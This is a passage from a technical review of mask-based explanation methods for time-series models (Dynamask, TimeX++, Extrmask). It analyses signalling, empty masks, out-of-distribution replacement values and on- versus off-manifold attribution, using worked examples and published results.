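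None of these experiments used time series. Their relevance to a time-series method depends on whether any part of it can learn to decode the mask. Dynamask has no such part, because it explains a model that is already trained and computes the replacements with a formula. A retrained copy of f, as in TimeX, can act as a decoder.

### When the replacement already gives the answer

Huang and colleagues recommend replacing I(Y; X′) with a direct check of whether f classifies the altered input correctly, measured by the cross-entropy between the correct label and f's prediction. Earlier graph methods had used the same formula as a convenient approximation, but they point out that it also guards against signalling, because f never learned the explainer's code. When the goal is to explain the model's behaviour, f's original prediction replaces the correct label.

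In the ±1 example, this works for only one of the two classes. Suppose f receives X′, with zeros in place of the masked readings. The signalling explainer replaces the n-th reading with 0 in both classes, and since 0 is not positive, f returns class 0 each time. In class 1, where the explainer keeps a −1 somewhere, that output is wrong, so the check exposes the signal. In class 0, where it keeps a +1 somewhere, the output is correct, so the explanation passes.

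Any mask passes in class 0, even one that keeps nothing, because f returns class 0 for a series of zeros. The table compares five explainers on this example and includes the two constant readings for the third.

| What the explainer keeps | Bits about the class | Bits about the series | f returns the right class in class 1 | f returns the right class in class 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the n-th reading | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
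| a +1 in class 0, a −1 in class 1 | 1 | 2 or more | no | yes |
| one of two constant readings, by class | 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| nothing | 0 | 0 | no | yes |
| the n-th reading in class 1, nothing in class 0 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |

The last explainer passes every check and has the maximum bottleneck score, but half of its explanations are blank. Someone who asked why a series was in class 0 would learn only that f's output for zeros is also class 0. Yet the n-th reading determined the class, since changing it from −1 to +1 would have changed the result. The deletion objective doesn't identify this reading either, because replacing −1 with 0 leaves the class unchanged.

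Azzolin and colleagues describe the same blind spot in their graphs. If only the green node remains, the red and blue counts tie at zero, and their example assigns such a tie to the class that green stands for. Removing everything else therefore reveals the violet signal but not the green one.

They propose a stricter test, which resembles the super-sufficiency condition described earlier. It restores different combinations of the removed parts and looks for the largest change in the prediction. On networks they had deliberately trained to mark green and violet nodes, this test rejected 48–49% of the explanations after 50 trials for each, while a test that swaps the unmarked part for that of another graph rejected 0–3%. But the stricter test would not help in the ±1 example, because restoring readings in a class 0 series can only change the n-th reading from 0 back to −1, and f returns class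 0 for both.

Filling the gaps with random draws of +1 and −1 instead does help. An empty mask then reproduces the class only half the time, so the mask has to keep the n-th reading for both classes. This relies on the classes being equally common. If only one series in a hundred sets off an alarm, typical replacement values will rarely set it off, so an empty mask will reproduce almost every prediction of "no alarm".

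An empty mask is sometimes a reasonable explanation. A silent series has no spike to highlight, and Huang and colleagues describe tasks in which one class lacks certain patterns, so the relevant part of the input is empty by definition. The ±1 model is different because the evidence for class 0 is in one identifiable reading, but an empty mask looks the same in both situations.

Tests on real time series suggest that the problem is common. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) trained two types of network on four standard datasets and ran occlusion tests, which replace the readings that an attribution ranks highest or lowest and record how f's output changes. Replacements that changed the predictions for one class often had little effect on another, and those with the best average results often had the largest gaps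 between classes. Baer and colleagues suggest that a replacement value such as zero can match what a network associates with a particular class, so inserting it strengthens the prediction.

Baer and colleagues' score is the class probability that remains after replacing the bottom-ranked readings minus the probability that remains after replacing the top-ranked ones. The best score is 1, and 0 means that the order made no difference. In the ±1 example with zeros, an attribution that correctly ranked the n-th reading first would score 1 in class 1 and 0 in class 0. Its average of 0.5 would make the explanation look mediocre, although the replacement caused the low score. Baer and colleagues therefore subtract half the gap between the classes, which lowers the score to 0. This makes the imbalance visible but doesn't show whether the attribution or the replacement caused it.

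### When one decisive reading costs too much

The second term of the bottleneck objective can also go wrong without any signalling. It penalizes information, but a person using the explanation cares more about how many measurements they have to look at.

In another example from Liu and colleagues, each reading before the n-th is a coin flip worth 0 or 1. The n-th reading is the sum of those n − 1 flips, one more flip that the series doesn't show separately, and Gaussian noise with variance 1. The class is 1 if the n-th reading exceeds n/2. That reading alone determines the class, so a compact explanation would keep only that reading. But the reading is continuous, so specifying it exactly takes infinitely many bits. Its score is therefore minus infinity for any positive α, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the objective selects the n − 1 coin flips instead.

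The case n = 4 shows that the conclusion needs some qualification. The three visible flips reveal 3 bits about the series but only about 0.20 bits about the class, because the hidden flip and the noise also matter. Their score, 0.20 − 3α, beats the empty mask's score of 0 only if α is below about 0.07. Signalling scores higher than the visible flips at every α. An explainer that keeps the first flip whose value is 1 when the class is 1, and keeps nothing when the class is 0, reveals about 0.92 bits about the class and 1.6 bits about the series.

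Real sensors also round their readings. If the fourth reading has two decimal places, it takes about 9 bits and scores better than the three flips at any α low enough for the flips to be worth keeping. The signalling explainer still scores better than the fourth reading once α exceeds about 0.01. The broader objection holds, however, because recording the same reading to more decimal places adds bits to the explanation without making it harder to read.

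### Penalising the mask directly

Liu and colleagues respond by changing both terms of the objective. They compare f's prediction for the altered series with its original prediction, and they replace I(X; X′) with two penalties on the mask:

disagreement between the predictions + α · (entropy of the mask) + γ · (number of readings kept)

The first penalty is the mask entropy from the Dynamask experiments, computed from each entry's probability π of being kept instead of its mask value, so it favours probabilities near 0 or 1. The second favours masks that keep few entries. In the coin-flip example, the penalty is now γ for keeping the fourth reading and 3γ for keeping the three flips, however many decimal places the sensor records.

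The formula that TimeX++ minimises in training is different. An appendix rewrites the two penalties as

Σ [π · ln(π / r) + (1 − π) · ln((1 − π) / (1 − r))]

where r is a probability that the user sets. This is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The rewriting contains a sign error. Expanding the formula gives the entropy with a minus sign, so the new penalty falls as the entropy rises, and it is lowest when every π equals r.

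Zheng and colleagues set r to 0.5 by default for attribution in the 2026 version of the method, so each entry's penalty is 0 at π = 0.5 and 0.69 at both 0 and 1. This penalty favours neither small masks nor values of π near 0 or 1. For counterfactual explanations, which look for changes to the series that would alter the prediction, they set r to 0.1, which favours keeping less.

The formula in *TimeX++* comes from graph explanation. *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (2022) derives a divergence of this kind as an upper limit on the information that the selected part of a graph carries about the whole. TimeX++ applies it to the mask probabilities alone, so it limits what the choice of readings can reveal about the series. This is useful because signalling exploits that choice, but the formula doesn't count the information in the values of the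 kept readings.

A mask trained this way may still rank the readings well. Its entries should settle near r for readings that don't affect the prediction and rise above r for readings it depends on. But when r is 0.5, a reader could easily take an entry of 0.5 to mean moderate importance, when the reading may have had no effect.

The empty-mask problem remains even with the original pair of penalties. An empty mask keeps no readings and has no entropy, so both penalties are zero. If f gives the original prediction when every reading is replaced, no other mask can do better. In the ±1 example with zeros, the explainer that leaves class 0 blank keeps half a reading per series on average, while the good explainer keeps one, so the explainer with the blank masks ranks first under the revised objective.

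Checking f's prediction rules out a learned code only if no other trained part can pass the answer along. A replacement network, for example, could do so by copying its input. The check also depends on f's output for an altered series that may be almost all zeros, and f may not have been trained on any such series.

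## What goes wrong when the masked series is unlike the training data?

Mask methods use f's output on an altered series as evidence about the original. But the developers trained and tested f on whole, unaltered series, and a series with half its readings overwritten is often unlike those. Liu and colleagues point out that even if the kept readings occur in the training data as part of longer series, they may never occur there in isolation, in which case f has not learned to classify them on their own.

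If two sensors on a pipe always agree, so that x₁ = x₂ throughout the training data, the functions x₁, x₂ and x₁ + 100(x₁ − x₂) fit that data equally well, and no test on real records could distinguish them. All three return 3 when both sensors read 3, but if masking replaces the second reading with 0, they return 3, 0 and 303. Which of these functions a trained network resembles depends on its architecture and random starting weights as well as on the data. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) states the general rule that if a quantity equals zero on all real data, adding it to any of a model's inputs does not change the model's predictions on that data. Time series have many such quantities, at least approximately, because neighbouring readings are close in value and variables move together.

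Earlier critics questioned whether the output changed because f lost information or because the input looked strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) disagree with this framing in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that, for a single trained model, the replacement caused the change and there is no second cause to separate from it. They object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but outputs on unfamiliar inputs also reflect the designer's choices and the random seed. Their example is a classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Hiding the word leaves only a placeholder that never occurred in training, so the importance of every word depends on the model's output for that placeholder, which no training example shaped.

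Masking artefacts can also raise the score for a class. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that tends to label as "dog" any picture with many random black pixels. If a method blacks out pixels in a photograph of a dog, those pixels may keep the "dog" score high. A preservation mask could then remove the dog itself and still meet its objective.

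### What the common replacements do to a series

Filling masked values with zeros in raw units produces an abrupt drop and return, such as a heart rate of 70, 0, 70. In data normalised to zero mean, filling with zeros is the same as filling with the average.

Replacing masked values with the average makes a series unrealistic mainly when the masked stretch is long. Suppose a patient's heart rate averages 80 over the day and falls to about 60 at night. Masking six hours of the night with this average makes the rate jump to 80, stay exactly there, and then drop back. Although 80 is an ordinary heart rate, six hours without any variation and an abrupt change at each end would be unusual.

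Blurs and moving averages reduce the abrupt jumps at the edges of the mask, but they also remove fast variation. On a heartbeat trace, a moving average with a window about as long as one beat flattens the rhythm into a nearly level line.

Noise has the opposite fault. The usual scheme, as Liu and colleagues describe it, replaces each masked entry with an independent draw from a normal distribution with that entry's mean and variance across the dataset. This restores the level and spread of the series but not its continuity. If consecutive readings have a correlation of ρ, the typical step between them is √(2(1 − ρ)) standard deviations. That is 0.2 for ρ = 0.98 but 1.4 for independent draws, so the filled stretch resembles readings from a faulty sensor.

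All of these rules also fill each variable separately, which can break the relations between variables. If a patient's blood pressure is 200 over 125 and the dataset's average systolic pressure is 120, replacing the first number with the average gives 120 over 125. The systolic pressure is then below the diastolic, which is impossible.

### The spike in the middle

A series has 13 readings, all equal to 1 except for spikes of 5 at steps 3, 7 and 11. The model counts any reading above 4 as a spike and flags the series if two neighbouring spikes are more than five steps apart. Both gaps here are four steps, so the model does not flag the series. We then replace only the reading at step 7.

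| Replacement at step 7 | Value | Longest gap | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero | 0 | 8 | yes |
| average of the series | 1.92 | 8 | yes |
| moving average, W = 1 | 2.33 | 8 | yes |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 1 | 2.60 | 8 | yes |
| independent noise | usually 0.3 to 3.7 | usually 8 | about seven times in eight |
| copy of another spike | 5 | 4 | no |

The noise row assumes a dataset in which nearly every series has a spike every four steps, with the first spikes spread evenly over the first four steps. At any step, a quarter of the readings are 5 and the rest are 1, which gives a mean of 2 and a variance of 3. Most of the noise draws fall between 1 and 5, the two values that real readings take.

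Only replacing the middle spike has this effect. Replacing the first or last spike leaves a single gap of four steps, which does not trigger the model.

Enguehard would call the flip a mistake, as in his own example of regular spikes. He thinks a good replacement would put another spike in the same place and leave the output almost unchanged. But the gap model does depend on the middle spike, because its rule uses the distance between spikes, and removing that spike doubles the distance. A method that generates realistic replacements might insert another spike there. It would then assign the reading little importance, because it never tests the model without a spike in that place.

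Fixed replacements compare the spike at step 7 with no spike, while Enguehard's replacement compares it with the spike we would expect from the rest of the series. The second comparison would show whether this spike's height matters, and for the gap model it doesn't as long as the height stays above 4.

Whether the flip is an artefact depends on the training data as well as on the replacement. If f is a monitor for missed heartbeats, its developers trained it on series with missing beats, so it learned to flag a gap of eight steps. The altered series is then in-distribution, even though a crude rule produced it. But if f was trained only on regular rhythms, to detect an unusually large final spike, it has never received a series with a gap. If its output changes when the middle spike disappears, the change may come from weights that training never corrected for such inputs. The flip looks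 the same in both cases, so an analyst would have to know the training data, or run f on real series with gaps, to tell them apart.

The middle spike's importance changes again if the replacement for step 7 is drawn from real series that also have spikes at steps 3 and 11. Suppose one in ten of those series has no spike at step 7. The average output then rises from 0 to 0.1, whereas a fixed replacement raises it to 1. If all of those series have the middle spike, the average stays at 0. For the same function f, the middle spike's importance can therefore be 1, 0.1 or 0, depending on how the gap is filled and how often real series lack that spike.

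### Should a method query f outside the data?

Researchers have argued over this choice mostly in connection with Shapley values, a way of sharing out a prediction among features. The method adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with its average effect on the output. At every stage something has to stand in for the features not yet added, just as something has to fill the masked entries of a series. Write S for the features already present. The two main candidates for the output at that stage are

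- off-manifold: the average of f(x_S, X_rest), with the rest drawn from the data without regard to x_S
- on-manifold: the average of f(X) over data in which X_S = x_S

Sarpong and Commey note that these agree only when the features are independent, which readings in a time series almost never are.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for measuring an input's relevance by intervening on it rather than conditioning on its value. They treat the inputs of the model f as causes of its output, however the quantities behind those inputs are related in the world. To learn what one input does, an experimenter sets its value directly, which breaks its link with the others. Conditioning keeps that link, so observing one input also changes what values to expect for the others.

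Their example is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability and always match. Suppose both are 1. The output is 1 and its average is ½, so the features share a credit of ½. On-manifold, learning that x₂ = 1 reveals that x₁ = 1, which raises the expected output from ½ to 1. Each feature therefore gets ¼, although f ignores x₂. Off-manifold, x₁ gets the full ½ and x₂ gets 0. Similarly, if a time-series model uses only the temperature at 10 o'clock, staying on-manifold would give credit to the readings at 9 and 11, because they nearly determine the one at 10.

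Janzing and colleagues set some inputs by hand and draw all the others together from their joint distribution. This preserves the dependencies among the drawn inputs. Independent noise breaks even those dependencies, so their argument does not support the usual noise padding for time series.

Frye and colleagues argue for staying on-manifold. Splicing records together means evaluating f where it has had no training, and they call this "garbage-in-garbage-out" problem the clearest reason to avoid splicing. To test their argument, they generated 10,000 records of 20 numbers. In 99% of the records, all 20 were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five readings centred on the opposite value. An outlier detector made of decision trees separated the two groups perfectly, and a correct explanation of an outlier should have ranked those five readings highest.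 Off-manifold explanations failed to do so in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and in two thirds at the highest. On-manifold explanations failed far less often.

The splicing itself caused the errors. When a record with hidden value 1 receives replacement readings from a record with hidden value 0, the mixture is an outlier regardless of which readings came from which record. Averaging out the middle spike also creates the irregularity that the model detects.

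Frye and colleagues also trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two versions made identical predictions for 98.5% of the data. The off-manifold value for sex fell to zero, while the on-manifold values were similar for both versions. Both kinds of value can be defended. The fine-tuned network had more or less stopped using the sex column, so zero fairly describes the function. But its predictions barely changed, presumably because it used features that correlate with sex, so zero would badly mislead someone checking it for discrimination.

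Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that the choice between on-manifold and off-manifold attribution depends on the use. Using a model of loan defaults, they set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their averages. This lowered the predicted risk far more with the off-manifold ranking, because the on-manifold ranking attributed importance to features that the model barely used. They also simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, using real expression data. There the on-manifold ranking recovered more of the 40, because the fitted model had picked only some genes from each correlated group. In a third example, on-manifold attribution gave body mass index a share in a mortality prediction although it was not an input to the model.

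Neither side's experiments test the other side's main concern. Janzing and colleagues tested linear functions, and so did Chen and colleagues, apart from a final conversion to probabilities in the loan model. A linear function follows the same rule everywhere, so it can't behave erratically away from the data. Janzing and colleagues also took α(x − average of x) as the correct answer for a feature with coefficient α. Chen and colleagues show that this formula is the off-manifold Shapley value, so the scoring assumed the off-manifold definition. The outlier experiment is biased the other way, because its reference answers describe why a record is unusual in the data, not how the trees compute their score.

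A mask explanation is a claim about the model f, so it is legitimate to query f on a masked series unlike the training data. The output is what f returns for that input, however unrealistic the input is. It becomes misleading when someone takes it to show how f handles real series, which is usually what they wanted the explanation for.

One proposal, *Threading the Needle*, tries to combine the two by multiplying f's output by the density of the data, so that implausible inputs count for little. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, object that this explains the product rather than f. With two independent standard normal features and f = exp(x₁²/2), the product does not depend on x₁. The random-baseline version of the method therefore gives x₁ no credit, even though f depends only on x₁.

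Taufiq and colleagues instead set features by hand, as Janzing and colleagues do, but average only over the mixtures that fall within the region of real data. A second model judges which mixtures qualify. In tests, the method was less sensitive to correlations than other on-manifold methods, but it can't distinguish between features that always match. In the example with f = x₁, setting x₂ to 1 and discarding the impossible mixture (0, 1) leaves only (1, 1), so each feature again gets ¼. For the gap model, if no real series had a gap of eight steps, the method would discard every mixture that lacked only the middle spike.

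Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that freely shuffling a variable's values between records produces flawed importance scores because the model has to extrapolate. They propose restricted alternatives.

### Measuring the distance from the data

In 2024, Liu and colleagues measured how far altered series lie from real ones. Zheng and colleagues published a table in 2026 for the same datasets and replacements, using the same three measures.

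Kernel density estimation places a small bump on each real series and adds the bumps together, so the estimated density is high where real series cluster. The score is the logarithm of that density at an altered series, averaged over many altered series, and higher is better. A log density can be greater than zero, although Liu and colleagues describe values near zero as ideal. Its size also depends on the number of readings and their units, so scores from different datasets aren't comparable.

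The Kullback–Leibler divergence, used earlier in the penalty on the mask, here compares the distribution of altered series with that of real ones. Applied literally, it would be infinite for zero-filling when readings are continuous, because real readings almost never equal exactly 0. The published figures are finite, so they must come from a smoothed or summarised version of the data, and they depend on the choice of smoothing.

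Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a similarity function k, which is typically 1 for identical series and falls towards 0 as they differ. Its square is

average k(real, real) + average k(altered, altered) − 2 · average k(real, altered)

This is zero if the altered series are as similar to the real ones as each group is to itself.

The table gives the 2026 figures for four synthetic datasets, in the order log density / KL divergence / MMD. Lower is better for KL divergence and MMD.

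| Masked entries filled with | FreqShapes | SeqComb-UV | SeqComb-MV | LowVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zeros | −37 / 0.144 / 0.077 | −90 / 0.399 / 0.167 | −257 / 0.739 / 0.248 | −432 / 0.597 / 0.105 |
| average | −37 / 0.147 / 0.078 | −83 / 0.325 / 0.111 | −230 / 0.455 / 0.074 | −429 / 0.571 / 0.095 |
| independent noise | −54 / 0.289 / 0.024 | −100 / 0.498 / 0.009 | −260 / 0.721 / 0.026 | −474 / 0.976 / 0.104 |
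| TimeX++ network | −29 / 0.096 / 0.016 | −58 / 0.060 / 0.078 | −191 / 0.038 / 0.014 | −426 / 0.538 / 0.073 |

For FreqShapes and SeqComb-UV, the 2026 figures are the 2024 ones rounded to three decimals, so they are not a second measurement.

TimeX++ has the best value in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Its training penalises the distance between its output and the real data, so a good result here partly shows that the training worked. On LowVar its advantage is small, at −426 against −429 for the average, with a spread of nearly 3 between runs.

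The exception is SeqComb-UV, which has one variable and 200 time steps. On this dataset, independent noise is the worst of the four fillings by density and KL divergence but the best by MMD, at 0.009 against 0.078 for TimeX++. Zheng and colleagues write that TimeX++ has significantly lower MMD than conventional masking, which is not true of this dataset. The pattern is milder on FreqShapes, where noise is again worst by density and KL divergence but second best by MMD.

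A single reading shows how log density and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can rank replacements differently. Suppose real values follow a standard normal distribution, and each is replaced with either the mean, 0, or a fresh random draw from the same distribution. The fresh draws have an average log density of −1.42, the same as real values. The constant 0 has a higher log density, −0.92, because it is at the distribution's peak. But with the kernel k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/2), the squared MMD is 0 for the fresh draws and 0.16 for the constant, which lacks the spread of real data. Over 200 independent readings, a flat line at the mean would have a log density of −184, while real series would average −284. A high density score therefore doesn't establish that a series looks real.

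That explains only part of the published pattern. Readings in a real series depend on each other, so noise is rougher than real data, and some of its low density score is justified. MMD can fail to detect this roughness if its similarity function responds mainly to overall level and spread. Neither table includes a row for untouched series held out from the density estimate, which would have shown what score real data get.

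The figures also depend on how much the masks hide, since a mask that keeps everything gives a distance of zero. None of the three measures involves f. Removing the middle spike changes one reading in 13, which is a small shift by most measures of distance, but it reverses the gap model's output. A large shift in a variable that f does not use would not change f's output.

### Is a sensor's own average in-distribution?

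*ARTA* (Hojjati and Armanfard, 2026), a method for detecting anomalies in multivariate sensor data, trains a detector together with a network that looks for the few time steps that most raise the anomaly score when altered. It alters a reading by blending it, as usual, with a replacement, here the sensor's average over the window. Hojjati and Armanfard describe the resulting series as in-distribution and on-manifold.

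Their evidence is a comparison of detection accuracy. Training with averages scored higher than training with zeros on nine of ten datasets, by 0.01 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the tenth, a dataset of human activities called OPP, averages scored lower, 0.35 against 0.37, although the text reports an improvement on every benchmark. The comparison reasonably supports training with averages, but it doesn't measure how close the altered windows are to real ones.

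Average-filled series may not be close to the training data. In the spike series, the window's average is 1.92, but no reading has that value. ARTA also masks whole time steps, so every sensor moves to its average at once. If a pump spends half its time off with no flow and half on with a flow of 10, the averages describe a pump that is half on. The distance figures for TimeX++ also support this doubt, since average-filled series were no closer to the data than zero-filled ones on FreqShapes and only slightly closer on LowVar. This evidence is indirect because Liu and colleagues averaged over the whole dataset, not over each window.

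The claim may still hold for ARTA's own detector, but for a different reason. The detector trains on both real and altered windows, so its training data includes average-filled windows even if no sensor could have produced them. This doesn't apply to a model trained only on real series.

Hase and colleagues recommend the same step as a deliberate remedy. They add to each training batch a copy of every input, with the original label and 50% to 95% of the words hidden at random. Across six text datasets, this lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points and made the models much more robust to hidden words. But the method requires control over training, and the resulting explanations describe the retrained model. Someone explaining a model already in use can change only the mask and the replacement values.

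## Does learning the replacement values help?

A moving average fills a gap from nearby readings, so it cannot restore a masked spike in Enguehard's series of regular spikes. A wider window doesn't help, because it mixes in many more low readings than spikes. Extrmask replaces the moving average with a neural network that takes the whole series as input and learns what to put in the gaps while the optimiser fits the mask.

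### The copying solution

The altered series is now

x′ = m · x + (1 − m) · NN(x)

where NN(x) is the network's output, a table of the same shape as x. Enguehard uses a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common type of recurrent network. A one-directional GRU computes each replacement from the readings up to that time step, so it generalises Dynamask's past-only average. A bidirectional GRU also reads backwards from the end of the series, and so generalises the centred moving average. His published code, *Source code for tint.attr.extremal_mask*, gives each series its own mask but fits one network across all the series in a run. A patient's mask can therefore depend on which other patients the analyst includes.

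Suppose the optimiser minimised only the usual preservation objective,

λ₁ · (sum of m) + error

where the error again compares f(x′) with f(x). Enguehard points out that this has a trivial solution. If m is 0 everywhere and the network copies its input, so that NN(x) = x, then

x′ = 0 · x + 1 · x = x

The prediction doesn't change, so the error is as low as it can be, and the blank mask incurs no penalty. This works for every series and every model, whereas the blank masks in the earlier ±1 example worked only because f happened to return the right class for a series of zeros. The loophole exists because the network receives the readings that the mask is supposed to hide.

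Enguehard's remedy is to charge for the size of the replacements. The full objective is

λ₁ · (sum of m) + λ₂ · (sum of |NN(x)|) + error

with both sums running over every variable and time step. It has no area penalty, no jump penalty and no search over areas.

### When copying costs less than keeping

For a single reading x, the optimiser has two ways to reproduce the value exactly. If the mask keeps the reading, the network can output 0 there, and the cost is λ₁. If the network copies the reading, the mask can be 0, and the cost is λ₂ · |x|. No blend in between reproduces x exactly. Copying is therefore cheaper whenever

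|x| < λ₁ / λ₂

The network doesn't need to produce an exact copy, because only f's output counts. For the single-spike alarm, with readings (1, 1, 1, 5, 1, 1) and a trigger above 4, the network can output a value just over 4 at the fourth step and 0 elsewhere. The mask is then blank, and the total penalty is about 4λ₂. If the network outputs only zeros, the mask needs a value just over 0.8 on the spike, for a penalty of about 0.8λ₁. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, marking the spike gives the lower penalty, about 0.8 against 4. If λ₂ is reduced to 0.1, the blank mask gives the lower penalty, about 0.4 against 0.8.

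Enguehard's results on the hidden Markov data show a similar switch. The table gives his scores for λ₁ = 1, and the last column adds the reading size below which copying a reading incurs a smaller penalty than keeping it.

| λ₂ | AUP | AUR | Copying is cheaper below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.01 |

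Readings as large as 10 must be very rare in these data, so at λ₂ = 0.1 copying gives a lower loss almost everywhere. The important readings scored only 0.08 on average. The same setting has the highest AUP in the table, because the few mask entries above zero are mostly for important readings. Tuning the method on precision alone would therefore produce an almost blank mask.

The sizes of λ₁ and λ₂ matter as well as their ratio. At λ₁ = 10, AUR never exceeds 0.27 for any λ₂, presumably because the penalty for keeping a reading is usually larger than the error it prevents. At λ₁ = 0.01, AUP is only about 0.5, since the mask keeps many readings that don't matter. Enguehard concludes that λ₁ should be close to 1 and λ₂ at least 1. He could find these values because he knew which readings were important, which an analyst with real data would not know.

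The last row also suggests that learning the replacement values may add little. At λ₂ = 100, a replacement of just 0.01 is penalized as much as keeping a reading, so the network can output little other than zeros. Yet the scores are about the same as at λ₂ = 1, where the network has far more freedom.

### The hidden Markov rerun

In Enguehard's main comparison on these data, Extrmask reached an AUP of 0.885 against 0.711 for Dynamask, and an AUR of 0.781 against 0.763. Its advantage over Dynamask is therefore mostly in precision, though some of the older baselines had slightly higher precision than Extrmask.

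The size of that advantage depends on whose Dynamask scores one uses. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment when they tested ContraLSP, which gives three sets of figures:

| Scores from | Dynamask, AUP / AUR | Extrmask, AUP / AUR |
|---|---|---|
| Crabbé and van der Schaar | 0.88 / 0.70 | not yet published |
| Enguehard | 0.711 / 0.763 | 0.885 / 0.781 |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.36 / 0.79 | 0.87 / 0.77 |

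Extrmask's scores are stable, while Dynamask's precision falls from 0.88 to 0.36. Enguehard attributes the differences between his results and the 2021 figures to faults in the original code. The area rule in his library may also contribute, since it tends to select the largest area on the list, and a larger mask usually has higher recall and lower precision. Extrmask's AUR is 0.08 higher than Dynamask's original score, and its AUP is barely higher.

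Enguehard also tried a deletion version. Telling the optimiser to move the prediction as far as possible from the original gives it no definite target, so he used f(0), the model's output for a series of zeros:

λ₁ · (sum of 1 − m) + λ₂ · (sum of |NN(x)|) + error between f(x′) and f(0)

This raised AUR to 0.863 but lowered AUP to 0.346. A third of the entries matter in this experiment, so a mask that marked everything would have an AUP of 0.333. The choice of target may be partly responsible, because replacing nearly everything with zeros is the surest way to match the output for an all-zero series at all 200 time steps. Enguehard suggests that changing a prediction is a less straightforward aim than preserving one.

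Two groups later tried to reproduce Enguehard's results. Fan, Cadigan and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility Study of "Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions"*, found some discrepancies but generally confirmed the main conclusions, including the advantage of preservation over deletion. Bant, Divák and colleagues (2024), in *On the Reproducibility of: "Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions"*, also found that Extrmask consistently beat the baselines, and they extended the tests to a weather dataset. But when they plotted the replacements from the preservation version, most looked like a constant zero signal, so they questioned whether learning the replacements mattered. Their revised deletion objective recovered meaningful replacements and sometimes outperformed preservation, so Enguehard's poor deletion scores may be due to his formula.

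### The hospital test

Enguehard's other main experiment explained a GRU that predicts, from 48 hours of intensive-care data, whether a patient will die in hospital. Nobody knows which readings this model uses, so he ran an occlusion test. He replaced the 20% of readings that each method ranked highest, about 298 of each patient's 1,488, and measured the cross-entropy between the new and original predictions. A higher value means the predictions changed more. He ran the test twice, once replacing readings with the patient's 48-hour average for that variable and once with zeros.

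He also tried a version of Extrmask with no network, in which every replacement is 0 and the altered series is m · x. The table shows the cross-entropy and, in brackets, the share of patients whose predicted class changed.

| Method | Test replaces with patient averages | Test replaces with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 0.097 (1.0%) | 0.106 (2.5%) |
| Extrmask with plain zeros | 0.116 (1.9%) | 0.305 (4.9%) |
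| Extrmask with a bidirectional GRU | 0.118 (1.9%) | 0.318 (5.7%) |
| Extrmask with a one-directional GRU | 0.122 (2.0%) | 0.344 (5.7%) |

The paper's comparison of networks under the zeros test has the headings for cross-entropy and comprehensiveness (the average change in the predicted class's probability) swapped. The error is visible in the bidirectional row, whose two values appear under the opposite headings in the main results. The table here uses the corrected headings.

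Even the best version changed only about 2% of predicted classes in the averages test. One likely reason is that the model predicts survival for most patients, and making a patient's readings more typical rarely reverses that prediction. Liu and colleagues ran the same tests and reported identical cross-entropies for Extrmask (0.118 and 0.318) and slightly higher ones for Dynamask (0.099 and 0.114).

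Enguehard also used the masks to describe what the model relied on. Averaged over positive patients, the masks put most weight on the anion gap (a measure of the blood's acid balance), bicarbonate, platelet count, systolic blood pressure and respiratory rate, and more weight on later hours than earlier ones. He checked the timing by masking the first or the last hours for patients the model predicted would die. Masking early hours made little difference, but masking the last 12 hours changed all of these predictions to survival. This is good evidence that the model needed the late readings to predict death, though it doesn't show that they would have been enough alone.

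### How much of the gain comes from learning?

Plain zeros account for nearly all of the bidirectional network's lead over Dynamask, 0.019 of 0.021 in the averages test and 0.199 of 0.212 in the zeros test. The remaining differences, 0.002 and 0.013, are well below the bidirectional network's standard deviations between runs, which were 0.008 and 0.057.

The evidence that learning helps is stronger for the one-directional network. In the zeros test it scored 0.344 against 0.305 for plain zeros, with standard deviations of 0.017 and 0.015 over five runs, so the difference is probably real. The gain over plain zeros is about a sixth of that network's lead over Dynamask in this test and about a quarter in the averages test. Enguehard had expected the bidirectional network to do better because it can also use later readings, and he kept it for his main results.

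He concludes that learned replacements are preferable to fixed ones, but the version that uses zeros also has a fixed replacement. Crabbé and van der Schaar mention this version, m · x, as a special case of their framework. The hospital results are therefore evidence against Dynamask's local averages more than against fixed replacements in general.

Enguehard offers a plausible explanation for why zeros work well. Many hospital measurements hardly vary over 48 hours, so Dynamask, which replaces values with local averages, can't detect the importance of a steady abnormal level. Zero is the average over all patients in these normalised data, so replacing such a reading with zero removes the abnormality.

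But Extrmask with plain zeros differs from Dynamask in its objective as well as its replacement, since it also drops the area and jump penalties. Separating these effects would require running Dynamask with zeros on the hospital records, or Extrmask's objective with a moving average, and Enguehard reports neither. Lu and colleagues ran Dynamask with zeros, but this doesn't settle the question because they used the white-box series. Those series fluctuate around zero, so a local average is usually fairly close to zero already.

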